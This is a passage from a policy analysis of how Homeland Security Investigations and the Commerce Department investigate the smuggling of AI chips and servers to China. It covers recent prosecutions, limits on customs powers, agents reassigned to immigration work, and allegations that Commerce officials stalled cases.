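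An anonymous tipster sent BIS some of the emails in early 2024, but the evidence of intent came two years later. On February 13, 2026, CBP and HSI stopped Kelly at Newark airport on his return from Rome and detained his phone and laptop in a border search, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The phone held a group chat called "GPU Partnership." In messages quoted by prosecutors, Zheng told Kelly not to mention China because doing so would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation.

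Within six weeks all three men were facing charges, but the search could still become a problem. Kelly landed almost two years after the last attempted purchase in the complaint, so if agents examined the phone without a warrant, his lawyers could argue, as Kim's did, that the agents were looking for evidence of a past crime. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a judge has excluded key evidence in one of the five AI chip prosecutions it covers, but doesn't identify the case.

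### The largest cases

HSI had no announced role in the largest AI chip prosecution. In March 2026 the government charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring* lists the FBI, BIS and the department's National Security Division as the investigators.

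HSI's role in the October 2026 case against Greg Lui, a California businessman, is less clear. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) includes comments on the arrest from FBI, DCIS and BIS officials, but none from HSI. This suggests that HSI did not lead the case, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role. HSI investigated the Tampa and Gatekeeper cases, and no HSI official commented in those announcements either.

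The Lui case also shows a limit of inspections. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers that went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China. The packing list stated that they contained GPUs that could not go to China without a license, according to Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). An officer who opened the crates would have found what the paperwork described, because the alleged lie was about where the servers would end up.

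The table gives the latest reported status of each defendant. Some of the older entries are probably out of date, since EconoTimes mentions judgments as well as guilty pleas in the five prosecutions.

| Case | Defendant | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | Under indictment, November 2025 |
| Gatekeeper | Hsu, Hao Global | Pleaded guilty, October 2025; Hsu's sentencing date was February 18, 2026 |
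| Gatekeeper | Yuan, Gong | In custody and facing charges, December 2025 |
| Georgia | Zheng, Kelly, English | Facing charges, March 2026 |
| Super Micro servers | Sun | Pleaded guilty, November 2026; sentencing due September 8, 2027 |
| Super Micro servers | Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; due in court May 3, 2027 |
| Super Micro servers | Chang | At large, December 2026 |
| Los Angeles | Lui | Under indictment, October 2026 |

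Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate the export rules, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to the Justice Department's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2026). The charges carry maximum sentences of up to 20 years, but a judge may impose far less. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

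### Three cases at the edge of customs powers

Suppose a manufacturer builds AI servers in Taiwan and a broker sends them to China through Malaysia. The servers never enter the United States, so there is no export in the ordinary sense and no smuggling from the United States. But US export rules also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. The foreign direct product rule can extend those rules to foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology or equipment. The broker may therefore violate ECRA.

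HSI can't conduct a border search of those servers because they never cross a US border. Its agents abroad can ask local police for help, and HSI can search a suspect's phone for evidence if the suspect flies to the United States. BIS is better placed to act first, since it controls the licenses and conducts checks on buyers overseas. Those checks can fail, though. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly set up thousands of fake servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to try to fool Commerce inspectors. Local prosecutors can sometimes do more. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

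When a Chinese-owned company buys chips in California and installs them there, the sale is not an export, and the rule on transfers within a country applies only to foreign countries. The company would break the law if it later shipped the chips abroad without a required license. If it already plans to do so when it buys them, the purchase can be part of the crime, and so can the sale if the seller knows of the plan. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Those deals may have been legal under the rules in force at the time.

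While the chips stay in California, agents would generally need a warrant to search for them. If HSI learns of a planned shipment, it can investigate undercover, ask CBP to stop the cargo, and have it searched at the port without a warrant. The FBI can run a similar criminal investigation, but it would need HSI or CBP to carry out the customs search.

The hardest case for HSI is a data center in Malaysia that rents its chips to a Chinese company over the internet. The chips don't move, so there is no shipment to inspect. Until recently, it was also unclear how far the export rules applied to such rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable."

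Under the November 2026 rule, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is a combined processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. A data center that starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after it receives the chips may also need a license, because the change of use can count as a transfer. Centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

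BIS is better placed to enforce this rule. It can use ECRA to demand the customer contracts and computing records that contain the evidence, and it can refuse the operator more chips. HSI might help if the operator lied to get the chips or if its executives traveled through an American airport, but BIS would have to do most of the work. Lawmakers have begun to question how well Commerce handles such cases. House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

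## Whether HSI has the agents, priorities and partners for export cases

HSI opened 1,503 export cases in fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). It reported 698 arrests, 292 convictions and 1,511 seizures, according to ICE's *HSI, US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security Sign New* (2024). Export cases made up about 5 percent of the roughly 29,500 HSI investigations and about 2 percent of the more than 33,000 criminal arrests that ICE counted worldwide that year.

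Mancuso told the Senate that HSI opened 32 percent more export and sanctions cases in 2023 than in 2022, and he attributed the increase to the agency's work on China. His wording does not make entirely clear whether the figure covers all export cases or only those tied to China. In October 2020 HSI had launched Operation Red Umbrella, a campaign against China-related crime that also covered fentanyl, illicit finance and the exploitation of university research.

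ICE's annual report for fiscal 2024 lists 823 criminal arrests, 487 indictments and 273 convictions from counter-proliferation investigations. If ICE counted both years the same way, arrests rose 18 percent from the year before and convictions fell slightly. Convictions often come a year or more after an arrest, so the small drop probably means little.

None of these totals separates technology from guns and oil. Operation Without a Trace, which targets firearms going to Mexico, produced 356 criminal arrests in fiscal 2024. If ICE included them in the 823, the operation accounted for more than two-fifths of the program's arrests. Cases involving chips or other advanced electronics could therefore rise or fall a good deal without changing the totals much.

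### Agents' time and the immigration crackdown

Critics of the Trump administration argue that immigration enforcement has weakened HSI's other investigations. For AI chips, the argument is that HSI moved agents to immigration work, that some of them had been working on export cases, and that chip investigations suffered as a result. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims, weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

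HSI moved agents to immigration enforcement. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made this HSI's primary mission, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *POTUS issues executive order setting Homeland Security Investigations priorities*. In an August 2026 audit of HSI's fentanyl work, the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that HSI's immigration hours rose by more than 1.7 million, or over 800 percent, in fiscal 2025, while its fentanyl hours fell by 31 percent. HSI also opened 24 percent fewer fentanyl investigations, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Fentanyl investigations and seizures dropped during Trump's immigration crackdown, federal watchdog says*.

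At 2,000 hours a year, 1.7 million hours equals about 850 people working full time. That would be roughly one in eight of HSI's special agents if agents did all of the work. But the burden was very uneven. One field office told the auditors that about 99 percent of its work was on immigration, and at another, a seven-person drug team shrank to two or three.

The auditors interviewed more than 100 agents at 11 field offices, according to States Newsroom's *Fentanyl seizures plummeted as Trump administration shifted focus to immigration* (2026). They also found problems unrelated to the immigration crackdown, including delays in getting money to buy evidence and too few referrals from CBP. ICE agreed to review its staffing by June 2027. But the recommendation concerned fentanyl, and returning agents to drug cases would not necessarily help the export program.

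HSI agents' civil immigration arrests rose from about 5,000 to more than 94,500 in fiscal 2025, according to *Homeland Dropped The Ball To Go After Immigrants, Drugs Arms Seizures Down* (Aleaziz, Nehamas and Keller, 2025), a New York Times article based on an internal HSI report. Criminal arrests rose 41 percent to more than 46,000, which a White House spokeswoman pointed out was a record. But the number of people indicted stayed about the same, and agents opened far fewer of what HSI calls "significant cases," such as investigations of global crime syndicates.

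An export investigation is more like those significant cases than like a quick arrest. Tracing a buyer and proving that a seller knew about the license rules can take months, and an agent who leaves for several weeks may lose an informant or miss a shipment. So these figures give some reason to worry about export work, though they don't measure it.

### Whether export cases lost agents

Fentanyl investigations lost more than 250,000 hours, only about 15 percent of the increase in immigration hours. The rest must have come from other investigations, overtime or additional staff. The auditors found that hours grew more for immigration than for any other type of investigation, so they evidently had figures for each type. But neither Alvarez nor States Newsroom reports a figure for counter-proliferation.

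The most direct evidence comes from the Iranian oil cases. About two dozen HSI and FBI agents had investigated Iran's black-market oil sales for nearly a decade, and by the end of fiscal 2024 HSI and its partners had disrupted 12 tankers, with forfeitures of nearly $374 million. Nehamas, Keller and colleagues report in *Homeland Security Missions Falter Amid Focus on Deportations* that the work slowed for months in 2025 because agents on immigration duty had no time to interview sources or draft seizure papers. One person told them that a task that once took a day now took two weeks. Ships and cash disappeared before agents could seize them.

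Roughly half a dozen people familiar with the effort gave this account, most of them anonymously. DHS did not answer the reporters' question about the agents. The Justice Department said immigration work had not stopped it from successfully pursuing other crimes. The account is still fairly strong evidence that the crackdown affected CPI's work, because ICE treats these oil cases as part of the program and the sources described specific delays. It doesn't show how many agents the program lost overall.

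Another possible sign is the fall in weapons seizures, from nearly 41,400 in fiscal 2024 to fewer than 11,200 in 2025. Part of CPI's job is to stop guns from leaving the country, though the count also includes weapons that had nothing to do with exports. The White House dismissed the drop, saying that such numbers fluctuate. That is partly fair, because seizures had doubled in 2024, but the 2025 figure was still only a little over half of the 2023 level.

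Administration officials also defended the shift itself, telling the Times that the crackdown was paramount to public safety and national security. A DHS spokeswoman said that terrorism, smuggling and several other crimes "all have a nexus to illegal immigration." Some export cases do have such a nexus. A defendant in the Tampa chip case was in the country on a student visa, and agents with both immigration and customs powers can use either in the same investigation. But agents also spent time driving detainees to jail and making arrests in store parking lots, which is unlikely to uncover a chip broker with a registered company and a freight forwarder.

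Earlier administrations also reassigned agents. Under President Biden, some left their investigations to help process migrants at the southern border, though current and former officials told the Times that the 2025 shift was larger.

### Chip cases during the crackdown

The chip prosecutions are the best evidence against the critics' argument. HSI helped investigate the Tampa, Gatekeeper and Georgia cases, which prosecutors announced between November 2025 and March 2026. Some of the work was done during the crackdown. The undercover visit to the New Jersey warehouse took place in May 2025, when the administration was pressing hard for more deportations, and HSI and CBP stopped Matthew Kelly at Newark in February 2026.

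HSI's leaders or local supervisors may have protected these cases because they were important. A chip investigation also needs few agents compared with a campaign of street arrests, so HSI could keep several going even after losing a large share of its working time. Other agencies shared the work in all three cases.

But prosecutions come only from investigations that succeeded. If an agent on immigration duty never followed up a manufacturer's tip, there would be no arrest and probably no public record. The hours agents worked on chip cases and the number of new cases opened each month would be much better evidence. Without those figures, it is reasonable to believe that the crackdown kept HSI from pursuing some chip cases, but nobody has shown that it did.

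The effect of the funding lapse from February to June 2026 is also hard to assess. Criminal investigators usually keep working during a lapse because federal law exempts work that protects life and property, but delays in pay, travel and purchases can slow them. Prosecutors charged the three men in the Georgia case in March, so the lapse did not stop that investigation. HSI now has three years of funding, so another fight over ICE's budget should disrupt its work less.

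Hiring could also help. ICE planned to add more than 14,000 people, and if enough of them become deportation officers, HSI could return its agents to criminal cases. Whether it does will depend on the administration's priorities, since the 2025 executive order treats immigration as HSI's main job, not a temporary assignment.

### One set of exports, two agencies

HSI's partners matter more when it is short of agents, and its main partner for dual-use goods is Commerce. In 1993 GAO complained that Customs and Commerce were duplicating each other's work.

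HSI and BIS tried to answer that complaint in March 2024 by signing an agreement to cooperate more closely. Its aims included fewer duplicate investigations, better use of limited staff and less risk of dangerous encounters between agents who didn't know about each other. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said the bureau had worked on more than 40 percent of its major cases jointly with HSI.

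That figure shows that the agencies often worked together, but BIS still handled more than half of its major cases without HSI. The figure doesn't measure how much of HSI's much broader caseload involved BIS. The agreement was also supposed to use "additional authorities" under ECRA. This could matter a great deal to HSI, which lacks some of that law's powers, but the announcement does not specify the authorities. ICE now marks the announcement as archived and not reflecting current practice, so the agreement's status is unclear.

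BIS has had its own staffing problems. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that the bureau suffers from "chronic underresourcing," according to CyberScoop. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that staff turnover at the bureau reached nearly 20 percent and that the number of licenses it processed fell by about a quarter. HSI relies on BIS's license determinations, so the loss of experienced licensing staff could also slow HSI's cases.

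### The stalled chip cases at Commerce

In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported more serious allegations, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials had interfered with their own department's investigations. Dozens of cases involving alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

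*'This stinks to high heavens'* (Edwards, 2026) recounts a CBS report that relied on four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm. One said that there had been "50 or 60 investigations" and that they were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Another described cases against high-volume exporters that "just went away." Frustrated investigators began sending cases to the FBI.

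The Super Micro case apparently took this route. A former law enforcement official told CBS that it began as an export enforcement case at Commerce, and that investigators don't normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up." Edwards also cites a Bloomberg report that, for a period in 2025, BIS staff had to send every request about Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the bureau.

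A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he had interfered in cases "completely false." Nvidia did not respond to CBS. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17.

The sources may have known that a case stopped without knowing why. Some cases may have been weak, and a department that licenses exports has legitimate reasons to talk to the country's largest chip designer. The Justice Department also credited BIS in the Tampa, Gatekeeper, Georgia and Super Micro cases, so the bureau was still working on chip smuggling. But the allegations are specific, and they fit CBS News' earlier report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), in which former officials described failures to act on evidence of smuggling. If even a few of the cases stopped for the reason the insiders gave, the main agency for dual-use exports was not reliably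 enforcing the rules on the most important of those exports.

### Waste or insurance

The Commerce allegations make the 1993 complaint look different, because an official at Commerce who wanted to stop a case would have had a much better chance if Congress had given the department all export investigations. HSI reports to another cabinet secretary, and its customs powers don't depend on Commerce's consent. It can open a smuggling case, search a shipment at the port and take the evidence to prosecutors even if BIS has lost interest.

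Commerce could still make export cases difficult, because prosecutors need its licensing records and may need its experts to testify. This matters less for a well-known chip such as the H100, whose classification is hard to dispute, than for an obscure machine part. Commerce also controls some measures that HSI can't replace. According to the Washington Examiner, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling, on a trade blacklist, but that Commerce "has the pen."

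Commerce investigators reportedly turned to the FBI rather than HSI, despite the 2024 agreement and the coordination center that HSI runs. The published accounts don't explain why. The FBI handles counterintelligence, so it was a natural choice for cases that might involve the Chinese state. HSI may also have seemed too stretched to take on more work, with so many of its agents on immigration duty.

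The FBI can investigate the same crimes, which makes it harder to argue that HSI in particular is needed as a backup. But the FBI lacks HSI's customs powers, and it was losing agents to immigration work too. An order in May 2025 affected 45 percent of the agents in its 25 largest field offices, according to *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Senate Homeland Security Committee's Democratic staff. The Justice Department's counterintelligence and export control section, which prosecutes these cases, also lost a third of its staff, according to the Niskanen Center's *The impact of reassigning 6700 federal workers to immigration*.

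Keeping two agencies creates extra work. Both have to train agents in a technical subject, and they have to keep checking that they aren't investigating the same people. Agencies sent about 17,000 such checks through E2C2 between its opening in 2012 and 2024, roughly 1,400 a year. ICE doesn't report how many found a conflict, so it is hard to tell how much duplication remains.

Those drawbacks are probably worth accepting. The two agencies have different powers, and the events of 2025 suggest that an investigator whose case is blocked needs another agency to take it to. But HSI can take on such a case only if it has agents free to work on it. HSI also offers little protection against a decision by the president, who can change the priorities of both departments at once.
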